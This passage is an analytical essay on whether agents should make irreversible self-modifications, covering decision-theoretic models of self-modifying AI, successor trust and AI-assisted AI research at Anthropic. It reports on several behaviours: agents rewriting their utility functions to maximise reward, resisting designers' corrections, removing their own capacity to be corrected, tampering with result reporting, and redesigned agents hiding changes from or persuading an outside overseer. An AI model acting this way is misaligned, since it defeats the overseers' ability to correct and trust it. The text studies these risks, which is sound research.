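The total is 42 + 34.8r. The trial beats staying if 34.8r is more than 8, so r must be above about 0.23. A trial can therefore be worthwhile even if reversal fails three times out of four.

That threshold is less reassuring than it looks, because the calculation uses the same r for both bad results. Failing to reverse the bad unknown outcome is 15 times as bad for the agent as failing to reverse a disappointment. Suppose the agent can always undo a disappointment but can undo the bad unknown outcome only one time in ten. The trial is then worth 42 + 4.8 + 3 = 49.8, slightly less than staying, even though reversal succeeds in almost three quarters of the cases that call for it. A good record of undoing mild failures is therefore weak evidence that trying a radical redesign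 is safe.

### Why reversal may fail

The redesigned agent may not want to go back, since the redesign may have made it content with anything. It may also reasonably resist, because going back would be another radical self-modification and it may no longer be able to picture its old life well. A presumption in favour of the existing design would protect the new design as soon as the change was complete.

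The modified agent may also fail to notice what it has lost, because the ability needed to notice may be gone too. Someone whose redesign dulled her curiosity would be less inclined to investigate what had changed. An AI system that no longer drew some distinction would check its own behaviour without it and find nothing wrong. The earlier agent can leave a written description of its values, but this helps only if the later agent still understands the description and cares about it.

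An agent that notices the loss and wants to go back may be unable to. A successor might have deleted the old design to free up memory, or rewritten the program that would restore it. Switching off a brain electrode stops the current, but the patient keeps the habits she formed and the debts she ran up while it was on. A change can also become harder to reverse over time, as when someone whose genome was edited has children before any harm appears.

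To reverse a bad result, the agent must notice it, then want to go back, and still have a working means of reversal. If each step has a 0.6 chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the probability of reversal is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the trial is worth about 49.5. At that value the agent should stay as it is, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed.

These reasons apply more strongly to some changes than to others. A person who takes a mild stimulant for a week will probably be able to stop, and will still know why she might want to. The obstacles grow as a redesign affects more of the agent's values, self-knowledge and control over its own design.

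### Ways to keep reversal possible

An agent can let a party that does not undergo the change, such as a doctor, a friend or a team of engineers, decide whether to reverse it. The arrangement is strongest if the change lapses after a fixed time unless that party renews it. Reversal then does not depend on whether the changed agent notices a problem or wants to go back.

A trial can be better than staying even if the outside party is poor at judging results that nobody could describe beforehand. Suppose the outside party undoes every result that was not on the agent's original list, good or bad. The hoped-for result still contributes 44.8, disappointment contributes 12, and the unknown outcome now contributes 0.20 × 50 = 10, so the trial is worth 66.8. That is 10 less than with perfect judgement, because this policy also undoes the outcome worth 150, but 16.8 more than staying.

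To follow even this policy, the outside party must recognise that something unforeseen has happened. A bad result might look just like the hoped-for one, especially if the redesigned agent hides the difference. A much more capable agent might also talk the outside party into renewing the change. When the agent is a person, reversal can also be morally difficult, because if she is competent and begs to remain as she is, a doctor or friend may rightly hesitate to override her. The wife of Parfit's Russian socialist faces a similar demand, but she only has to refuse a request, while the doctor would have to alter the patient's mind against her will.

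Keeping a copy of the old design preserves the means of reversal, which is one reason AI developers store earlier versions of their systems. If someone runs the copy, it can also serve as the outside party, with exactly the values that the agent had before the change. People have no equivalent, because a diary or a recorded statement preserves only some of what a person thought, and nobody can restore her from it.

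Restoring the agent from a copy does not undo what the redesigned agent has done to the world. Let D be the damage, measured by the agent's present values, that a badly redesigned agent does before someone replaces it. If reversal is otherwise certain, the trial is worth 76.8 − 0.10 × D, so it beats staying only if D is less than 268. Starting the copy also does not stop the redesigned agent. If nobody can shut that agent down, both agents will exist, and the −250 outcome may continue.

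The agent can instead run a partial trial by changing one ability, making a weaker change, or redesigning a copy. Grant and Quiggin's modified precautionary rule would permit such a trial if it limited the possible loss. The main advantage is that an agent with its original values makes the final decision. Suppose a free partial trial warns of the bad unknown outcome with probability d, never gives a false alarm and reveals nothing else. The agent goes through with the irreversible redesign unless warned, in which case it stays as it is and gets 50 instead of −250. This plan is worth 42 + 0.10 × 300 × d, or 42 + 30d, so it beats staying without a trial if d is above about 0.27.

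Whether a partial trial can reach that figure depends on how much the agent can learn about a large change from a small one. Fisher and Hanemann call this relationship, in the case of land development, the "information production function". They describe a model by the economist A. Myrick Freeman in which any development, however small, yields all the information. If self-modification worked that way, the agent should begin with the smallest change it could make. But if a system acquires new concepts only after a large change to its architecture, it would learn nothing about their effects from small trials. In that case d would be zero, and a run of successful trials might make the agent too confident. Testing a fully redesigned copy avoids this problem, although the copy may behave differently once it leaves the test.

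When a redesign might change the agent's values, the most important safeguard seems to be an outside party with the power to let the change lapse, because a stored copy is of little use if nobody who wants to restore it can do so. The outside party could also combine the remedies by keeping the original, redesigning a copy in isolation and deciding what to do with the result. For a person, the closest substitute is a limited change that wears off on its own.

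### When waiting is a mistake

An agent can wait too long. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, considers an investor who faces an irreversible project while information about its returns is still arriving. She should commit only when the cost of deferring the project exceeds the expected value of the information she would gain by waiting. Once it does, she should stop waiting. Otherwise an agent that always hoped to know more next year could put off a good change forever.

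Acting now becomes the better choice if we change one number in the running case. Suppose the agent is a person with a disease that is slowly damaging her brain, so staying is worth 40 instead of 50. The irreversible redesign is still worth 42. If she cannot try it first and must accept it today or lose the chance, she should accept.

If she can wait, whether she should depends on what she would learn. Perfect information would be worth a great deal. If staying as she is has a value of 40 and she knew the result in advance, her expected value would be 0.56 × 80 + 0.24 × 40 + 0.10 × 150 + 0.10 × 40 = 73.4. If the offer has a chance s of still being open when she learns the result, waiting is worth 40 + 33.4s. Acting now is better only if s is below about 0.06, so waiting can be better even when the offer will probably expire.

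Waiting is worth less when it provides poor information. Suppose waiting would give her only the results of a study with a one-in-ten chance of revealing the −250 outcome in advance. The study would raise the value of her plan by 0.10 × 0.1 × 290 = 2.9, from 42 to 44.9. If the delay would reduce the plan's value by more than 2.9, for instance because her disease progresses in the meantime, she should act now. The case for acting now is strongest when the agent would learn little by waiting, which may be common when nobody has gone through a comparable redesign.

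Refusing can also be irreversible. A patient may pass the stage at which surgery could help, and an agent may lose the money, skills or time that the change requires. Treich gives the example of ozone depletion. Scientists knew by 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, but governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals responsible, until 1987. Those who waited for more evidence let lasting harm build up. Precautions can be hard to undo as well. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) quotes the economist Charles Kolstad's point that a society that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low cannot immediately recover the money it spent on equipment. An agent therefore has to compare which later choices each option would rule out.

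An agent can get some information only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. They accept that the need to learn this way strengthens the case for some development. But they think the uncertainty in most environmental decisions is about the costs of development or the benefits of preservation, which scientists can study without developing anything.

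An agent considering a radical redesign can learn some things while it waits and others only by changing. Engineers can study a new architecture without putting it into use, and doctors can study patients who have had milder treatments. But neither can tell the agent what the new experiences would be like for it, just as Mary cannot learn from science what it is like to see red. If that is the information the agent needs, waiting adds nothing to the value of staying as it is and may leave the agent worse off. This supports a trial or a small first step, and it supports an immediate, irreversible redesign only if nothing smaller would be informative.

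When an agent can choose how far to change, the prospect of learning may even justify a larger first step. Gollier and colleagues study someone who consumes a possibly toxic product in two periods and learns more about its toxicity before the second. The damage depends on her total consumption. She has a reason to consume more now, because she can cut back if the news is bad, but also a reason to consume less, because good news will lead her to consume a lot later, which exposes her to more risk.

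Which reason wins depends on the shape of her utility function v. Gollier and colleagues show that better information leads her to consume less in the first period only if her prudence is more than twice her absolute risk aversion:

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

The primes mark the first, second and third derivatives of v. Absolute risk aversion measures how much she dislikes a small gamble, and prudence measures how strongly a riskier future makes her save. In one standard family of utility functions, absolute risk aversion at consumption level x is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, where γ is a fixed number. The condition reduces to γ < 1. Someone more risk-averse, with a γ of 2, should consume more now if she expects to learn than if she does not.

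Economists dispute how often such exceptions arise. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the condition is sufficient but not necessary for greater caution, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds widely, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits between periods. The dispute is about choices of degree. For all-or-nothing choices, such as the irreversible redesign in the running case, Narain and colleagues accept the original result of Arrow, Fisher and Henry.

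An agent that modifies itself in stages must choose how large each step should be. If it will learn later whether the modifications cause cumulative harm, it may be right to take a larger first step and plan to stop if they do. But the model behind this conclusion assumes a consumer whose utility function stays the same, so she will want to stop if she learns of the harm. A Gandhi who has taken several pills may learn exactly what they do and still want the next one, because the pills have changed what he wants.

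## Formal models of artificial agents that rewrite or bind themselves

A machine that could edit its own code could change its own values, as the pills change Gandhi's. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard mathematical model of such a machine. At each step, the agent acts in the world and also chooses either its next utility function or its next policy, the rule that turns everything it has observed so far into an action. The environment then sends back an observation. The agent can make any change to itself at any step. No real machine has that much freedom, but a guarantee that holds for this agent also holds for more limited ones.

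The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later versions still pursue them. Everitt and colleagues examined this argument and found that whether a system protects its goals depends on how it values its own future.

### Three ways to value one's own future

In the model, each step brings the agent a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. If γ is the discount factor, the agent's whole future is worth:

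u₁ + γ × u₂ + γ² × u₃ + …

This sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The agent still has to decide which utility function to use to judge a future step, and which policy it expects to be following by then.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future actions to come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present or its future policy | gains by changing its goals |
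| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | may change itself by accident |
| Realistic | its present utility function | its future policy | makes only harmless changes |

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for legal moves and for winning. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest play would earn it 0.5 per step, making its future worth 5. After the change, it would rate every future at 10. A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then, so it makes the change. The proof is that no plan can be worth more than the maximum, and this one reaches it.

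The ignorant agent predicts the future as though its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it has just replaced that policy. It therefore sees changing itself as no better or worse than not doing so, and may do either. A Mars rover of this kind could drive into a rock and damage its own circuits without expecting any loss.

The realistic agent foresees that a player who is satisfied with every result will play chess badly. If the altered agent would earn only 0.1 per step by the old standard, the change is worth 1 instead of 5, and the agent leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. They admit that this agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since it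 maximises the same quantity they use to measure performance. The result is useful because it shows that designers do not have to punish self-modification to prevent the harmful kind, so the agent remains free to make its code faster.

In the running example, a hedonistic agent would accept the redesign that makes it content with anything, because afterwards it would value every life at 150. An ignorant agent would expect life to go on as before either way, so it would value both options at 50. A realistic agent would value the redesign at 52 + 0.2u, but the theorem does not help it find u. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each change would do to it, and they say this is the assumption they would most like to relax.

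They also assume an agent that already chooses perfectly, so no change of policy could improve its results. A system that makes mistakes could benefit from a better successor, and the theorem gives it no reason to refuse one.

An agent's commitment to its present utility function also has unwelcome effects. If the designers specified the function badly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent will prefer to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also remove any tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers utility in the short term. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) proposes that designers use audits and built-in restrictions to stop a self-modifying agent from removing its own capacity to be corrected. That capacity matters even more for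 an agent that expects to discover new possibilities, because its present utility function may not cover them.

### Small errors that grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but drops the assumption that the agent is perfectly rational. It considers four flaws: the agent may choose slightly worse actions than the best available, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too heavily. Self-modification can make the damage grow over time only with the first flaw.

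Suppose an agent's choices are always within ε of the best possible, judged from the first step. Because of discounting, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t − 1) × δ at the first step. The agent may therefore accept any later loss that shrinks below ε when it looks ahead. The loss it can suffer, measured from step t onwards, is at most:

min(ε / γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ))

The first term grows exponentially, and the second is the most that anyone could lose. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, or 1% of the maximum of 10, the bound rises like this:

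| Step | Largest possible loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 23 | 1.0 |
| 34 | 3.2 |
| 45 | 10 |

By the 45th step the agent may have turned itself into one that achieves nothing. If γ is 0.99, with the same initial error of 1% of the maximum, this could happen by the 460th step. Tětek and colleagues prove that some agents lose almost this much, so the bound can be tightened by at most a small factor.

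The harm can also depend on chance. In a case adapted from theirs, an agent changes itself so that it will act badly forever if it sees a signal that has a 1% chance of appearing. If the signal appears, the agent loses 9 out of a possible 10. Before the agent knows whether the signal will appear, its expected loss is only 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, which is within the permitted error of 0.1.

An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong goals or beliefs does no worse with the ability to modify itself than without it. It avoids further drift because it would judge that drift a loss by its own nearly correct standards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step lowers total discounted utility by at most 0.2, and beliefs that are wrong by up to 0.01 lower it by at most about 1.65. If the beliefs are wrong by 0.2, the bound is 12.9, which guarantees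 nothing because the maximum utility is 10. An agent that has overlooked a likely result of its redesign could easily have beliefs this wrong.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues do not show that a typical flawed agent would deteriorate, and they leave out anyone who could step in and correct it. The later losses are not a mistake for an agent that truly cares less about later steps. The result is most worrying when designers care about the distant future and added discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

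### Trusting a cleverer successor

An agent that builds a more intelligent successor generally can't predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would hardly need the successor. It therefore can't simply check the successor's actions against its own values. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) describes the resulting problem, in which the first agent decides exactly what the successor will be like and wants it to reliably pursue the first agent's goals, even though the successor is much more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff began the formal study of this problem in 2013, and Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares continued it in 2015 under the name "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

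Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered agents that act only when they can prove that an action is acceptable. Such an agent could approve a successor without predicting its actions if it could prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same rules of proof, the agent has to prove that whatever it proves itself is true. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, rules this out.

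Take any statement φ, and suppose the agent can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true". Logicians know how to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if I can prove L, then φ is true". The agent can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove L. Then I can also prove that I can prove L, and from these two facts together I can prove φ.
2. I trust my proofs of φ, so φ is true.
3. I have now shown that if I can prove L, then φ is true. But that is L itself, so I have proved L.
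4. Since I can prove L, φ is true.

The argument holds for any φ, so an agent that trusted all its own proofs could prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can establish that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove that statement. The agent can still trust a successor with weaker rules of proof, but then each generation would have to reason less powerfully than the one before.

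To avoid this problem, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests using the successor only as an assistant that proves theorems for the first agent. This is safer, but the first agent must carry out every action itself. Another possibility is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief also become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two that stay consistent.

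A third approach replaces proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use this to sketch conditions under which an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They say a property "tiles" when agents that have it are not motivated to remove it from their later selves.

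An agent may distrust its later self even if the two share the same values. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 on average, but once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it $10. An agent that recalculates after the toss will refuse, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays.

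Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes an agent's need to rewrite itself. An updateless agent always does what it would have wanted to commit to at the start, judged by its original probabilities. Demski and colleagues first consider a version that chooses its whole policy at once. If its payoff depends only on what it does, not how it thinks, this agent gains nothing by modifying itself. However, it has planned all its later actions in advance, so it is not relying on the judgment of a more intelligent agent.

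Demski and colleagues' more interesting theorem concerns an agent that chooses each action when the time comes. The agent knows that its later self will follow the same decision rule, but not what that self will do. They prove that this agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself, but the proof needs five assumptions. One is that each modification changes the response to only one observation, which excludes any radical redesign. Another nearly requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found it, and consider it a weakness.

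They also expect any realistic version to keep some limit on modifications, because an agent that learns from experience can never finish observing the consequences of a permanent change to itself, and so cannot learn how good the change is. A trial of limited length would miss any harm that came after it ended.

### Tests for a successor

In practice, developers are more likely to test a proposed successor than to prove theorems about it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, if the test must always finish and there is no limit on how long candidates may run.

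The proof constructs a candidate program that runs the test on itself, then fails at its task if the test accepts it and succeeds if the test rejects it. Either verdict is therefore wrong. Adding randomness does not help, and neither does hiding the test, because the candidate exists whether or not anyone can find it. It also does not help to ask only for a search program that finds one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one.

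A test can be reliable if it accepts only candidates that come with a proof of improvement, but it will then miss infinitely many real improvements. The other remedy is a time limit. A candidate that would defeat the test by running all of it inside itself cannot finish in time, but success then means only success within the limit.

That substitution can do harm without any trickery. Suppose a system solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the system fast at one task and unable to do another, which raises its measured score by 1 and lowers its true score by 1. After five updates it does five tasks quickly and can't do the other five, so both scores are 5. An occasional test with a much longer time limit would reveal the loss.

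This weakens but does not refute the case for a redesign in many small, tested stages. Moser and colleagues prove what can happen in the worst case, and they note that their theorems don't cover a test that consults a human. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that when a system revises the mechanism that selects its successors, developers have to recheck any guarantee they had about the old mechanism. The survey leaves open how well goals persist when systems built on language models make such revisions many times.

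### Carrying values into a new picture of the world

Even a loyal and well-tested successor may be unable to apply the old goals. Suppose a machine learned a physics in which heat is a fluid, and its goal is to keep as much of it as possible in a tank. Its successor discovers that no such fluid exists. The successor could maximize the tank's energy or its temperature instead, but a large lukewarm tank may hold more energy than a small hot one, so these two translations of the goal can lead to different actions. The old goal doesn't determine which translation is right, because its designers never had to choose between them.

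Peter de Blanc described this problem in 2011 and called it an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. If the agent replaces its ontology, its utility function may no longer apply to anything. De Blanc proposed matching new states to old ones by how they behave. Two states correspond if the same actions lead from each to corresponding results with similar probabilities. When no match is exact, a new state can correspond partly to several old ones, and its value is the average of theirs.

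In the running example, a newly understood outcome might behave 70% like the hoped-for result and 30% like the disappointing one. It would then be worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65. This procedure is sensible if the new ontology mostly describes the old world in more detail.

Averaging the values of known results is a poor guide to outcomes that are new in kind, because an average cannot lie outside the range of the values that go into it. An agent that matched new outcomes only to two results, worth 30 and 80, would value all of them between 30 and 80. Even at the bottom of that range, the redesign would be worth 52 + 0.2 × 30 = 58, so the agent would always go ahead. It could not conclude that an unforeseen outcome was worth −250, because nothing on its old list was that bad. Adding a terrible outcome to the list would widen the range, but the agent would still need a reason to match the new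 outcome to it.

Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's actions and observations, which stay the same however the agent models the world. The drawback is that designers must express every goal in those terms. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports its results.

The models differ in how much they require an agent to describe beforehand:

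| Model | What the agent may not know | What the model takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | which observation will come next | every possible observation, a utility for every history, and the effect of each change |
| Tětek and colleagues | the exact probabilities, utilities and best actions | the same possible observations, and a limit on the size of its errors |
| Demski and colleagues | which action its later self will choose | every possible observation and action, and the rule its later self will follow |
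| Moser and colleagues | how good a candidate really is | a fixed standard of improvement that applies to every candidate |
| De Blanc | which states a later ontology will contain | the new ontology, once the agent has it |

The first three models cannot represent "??". An agent in them can be uncertain, or even badly mistaken, but every observation it makes is already on its list. Moser and colleagues need a standard that already ranks the results, although their test does not have to predict what a candidate will do. De Blanc allows for something new but explains how to value it only after it is discovered, which is too late for an agent deciding whether to make an irreversible change.

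### Commitment as self-modification

An agent that binds itself to a plan changes how it decides, so binding commitment is a form of self-modification. Gandhi's arrangement with his friend binds him from outside, whereas a machine could bind itself by rewriting its own code so that it will carry out the plan whatever it later learns. This change can be as irreversible as any other, even though it may look small.

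Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask in *Open-minded updatelessness* what should happen when an agent makes such a commitment and then thinks of a possibility it had missed. They worry about advanced AI systems that bargain with one another. A system that commits first can force the others to adapt, so each has a reason to commit early, before it has thought of everything relevant.

One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). Alice faces an opponent who predicts her whole plan perfectly and moves first. She loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves and he dares, and nothing if he swerves and she dares.

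An ordinary opponent will swerve if he predicts that Alice would dare no matter what, and will dare if he predicts that she would give way. Alice therefore does best to commit to daring, even though she would be better off swerving if he dared. The commitment is risky only if the opponent might be reckless and dare whatever he predicts. A reckless opponent need not be irrational, since he might have odd preferences or have bound himself earlier because of some idea of fairness.

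If the chance of a reckless opponent is p, Alice's two plans are worth:

Always dare = −10 × p

Swerve if he dares = −1

Swerving is better if p is greater than 0.1. If p is 0.05, always daring loses her only 0.5 on average, so she should keep to it. If p is 0.2, it loses her 2 on average, so she should plan to swerve.

Now suppose that it has never occurred to Alice that an opponent might be reckless. She commits to daring, expecting to lose nothing. Then the opponent dares, and she realizes that reckless drivers exist. An agent who reconsidered now would always swerve, since swerving loses 1 and crashing loses 10, but ordinary opponents would predict this and dare against her every time. A "closed-minded" updateless agent ignores the discovery and drives on. An "open-minded" one asks what probability she should have given to reckless opponents at the start, had she thought of them, and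 follows the plan that would have been best then. If that probability is 0.2, she swerves. If it is 0.05, she drives on, even though she may crash.

Macé and colleagues leave open how she should arrive at the figure, which reverse Bayesianism does not determine. As an unrealistic illustration, they give every kind of opponent equal probability, which makes the figure 1/2. They find it more plausible for her to consider what sort of process, such as evolution, might have produced her opponents.

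Closed-mindedness has another problem when the discovery is about the rules. If Alice learned that her planned move was impossible, her commitment would no longer determine what she should do. She could choose the nearest possible move, but she would need a way to decide which was nearest.

### How openness can be exploited

An ordinary opponent who knows that Alice is open-minded can take advantage of her. Suppose she would give reckless drivers a probability of 0.2 if she thought of them. If the opponent swerves, she never thinks of them, so she dares. If he dares, she thinks of them and swerves. He predicts this and dares, so she loses 1. He would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

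She may still have been right to be open-minded. Openness lowers her payoff by 1 against each ordinary opponent, who exploits it, but raises it by 9 against each reckless one, because she avoids a crash. If 80% of opponents are ordinary and 20% are reckless, openness gains her an average of 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 per opponent.

Macé and colleagues also define a compromise, an agent that changes its plan after a discovery unless doing so would make it exploitable. In this game, the compromise leads Alice to keep daring, so she crashes in a fifth of her games and loses 2 on average instead of 1. They conclude that the compromise gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation, and they prefer the fully open-minded agent. Given their numbers, this seems right, because avoiding exploitation does little to make up for crashing that often.

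Their preference depends on Alice having a good estimate of p. If she raised her estimate each time an opponent behaved strangely, opponents would have a reason to behave strangely, and she might overestimate how many are truly reckless. If p were really 0.02, a closed-minded Alice would lose only 0.2 on average, whereas an Alice persuaded that p was 0.2 would lose 1. She can reduce this danger by basing her estimate on where her opponents come from, as Macé and colleagues suggest, instead of on how they behave. It would also help to include a "??" column from the start for opponents she had not thought of, since she might then have hesitated to commit herself. But once she had thought of reckless drivers, she would still have to decide whether to follow her old plan or the one she would make now.

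### When to close one's mind

An open-minded agent could rewrite itself to be closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would want to do so only if openness took too much computation, if it expected openness to lead it to beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse, or if others would treat it differently once it was closed-minded. For instance, other agents may find a fixed plan easier to predict, which makes the plan a more effective threat.

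The fear of acquiring beliefs or preferences one does not endorse is the most relevant to radical redesign. Parfit's young Russian binds himself because he expects to lose his ideals, not because he expects to learn that they were mistaken. An agent has a good reason to bind itself against such a change. But a commitment that shuts out corrupting influences may also shut out discoveries the agent would have welcomed, and an agent that cannot describe its future discoveries will find it hard to write a rule that excludes only the corrupting influences.

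Demski defended openness on different grounds in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. He imagines that Omega returns every week, always referring to the same coin toss. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100 every week, forever. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000 for every week in which you would have given up the $100 if it landed tails. An updateless agent always pays, because by its original probabilities the policy of paying is worth an average of $4,950 a week. Demski expects many people to feel, by the hundredth week, that they are wasting money on a world that never existed.

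His more serious worry is about where the original probabilities come from. To learn about an unfamiliar world, an agent has to begin by taking many strange possibilities seriously. Suppose it begins by assigning a 50% probability to finding itself in a world of lizards who richly reward agents for not being updateless. The agent actually lives on Earth and has seen no lizards. It will still turn down Omega's offers on Earth if the imagined lizards would reward it enough for doing so, because it keeps acting on its original probabilities. It may therefore never act on what it learns.

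A defender of strict updatelessness can reply that the agent has a good reason to act this way, since by its own probabilities the lizards are worth pleasing. Demski answers that the agent should stay committed to these probabilities only if they were sensible to begin with. He imagines designers who want to give an AI system humans' starting beliefs but cannot decide between two candidates. If acting on an even mixture of the two would lead to catastrophe, the designers would want the system to find out which candidate was correct and then stop deferring to the mixture. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which starting beliefs they endorse.

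The defender also objects that an agent that changes its starting probabilities will be tempted to rewrite itself to stop changing them. In 2024 Demski could reply that nobody had proved that updateless agents avoid rewriting themselves. He and his colleagues sketched such proofs the following year, but only for agents whose starting beliefs meet demanding conditions. An agent with poor starting beliefs might still rewrite itself, so his reply still partly holds.

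Demski does not have a general rule for which discoveries an agent should act on, but an example in *Understanding Trust* gives a partial answer. Omega's coin is now biased, and you see some practice tosses before the real one. If Omega bases its payment on what you would do after seeing those tosses, you should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay only if it is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and treat the coin as fair. Ignoring a piece of evidence is beneficial only when someone else's treatment of you depends on what you would have done without it.

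An agent deciding whether to redesign itself may face neither Omega nor a rival driver. If nobody will treat it better for ignoring what it learns, the strategic argument for doing so does not apply, and it can revise its plan whenever it thinks of something new. An AI system that designs its successor while competitors watch is closer to Alice's position, and it may be tempted to fix the successor's goals early so that they have to adapt.

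## What AI developers do about changes they cannot foresee

AI systems already help design their successors at competing companies. The most detailed outside account of this work is about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026.

### How much AI contributes to AI research

METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

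METR concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

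METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR does not think AI can yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. For now, people design the next Claude with a great deal of help from AI.

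Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. The benchmark trend is public, but METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are not, so readers largely have to trust METR on that part of the finding.

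### A threshold for speed

Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company sets out two ways of meeting it. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other requires three things:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
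2. Automated research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling here means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold over a given period, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would give a gain of about 9 × 9 = 81. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three periods' worth of algorithmic progress in one.

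The extra work this takes could be much larger than "double" suggests. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms. On that assumption, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. She puts the present figure at perhaps ten times, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, people have far less time to examine each change than they used to.

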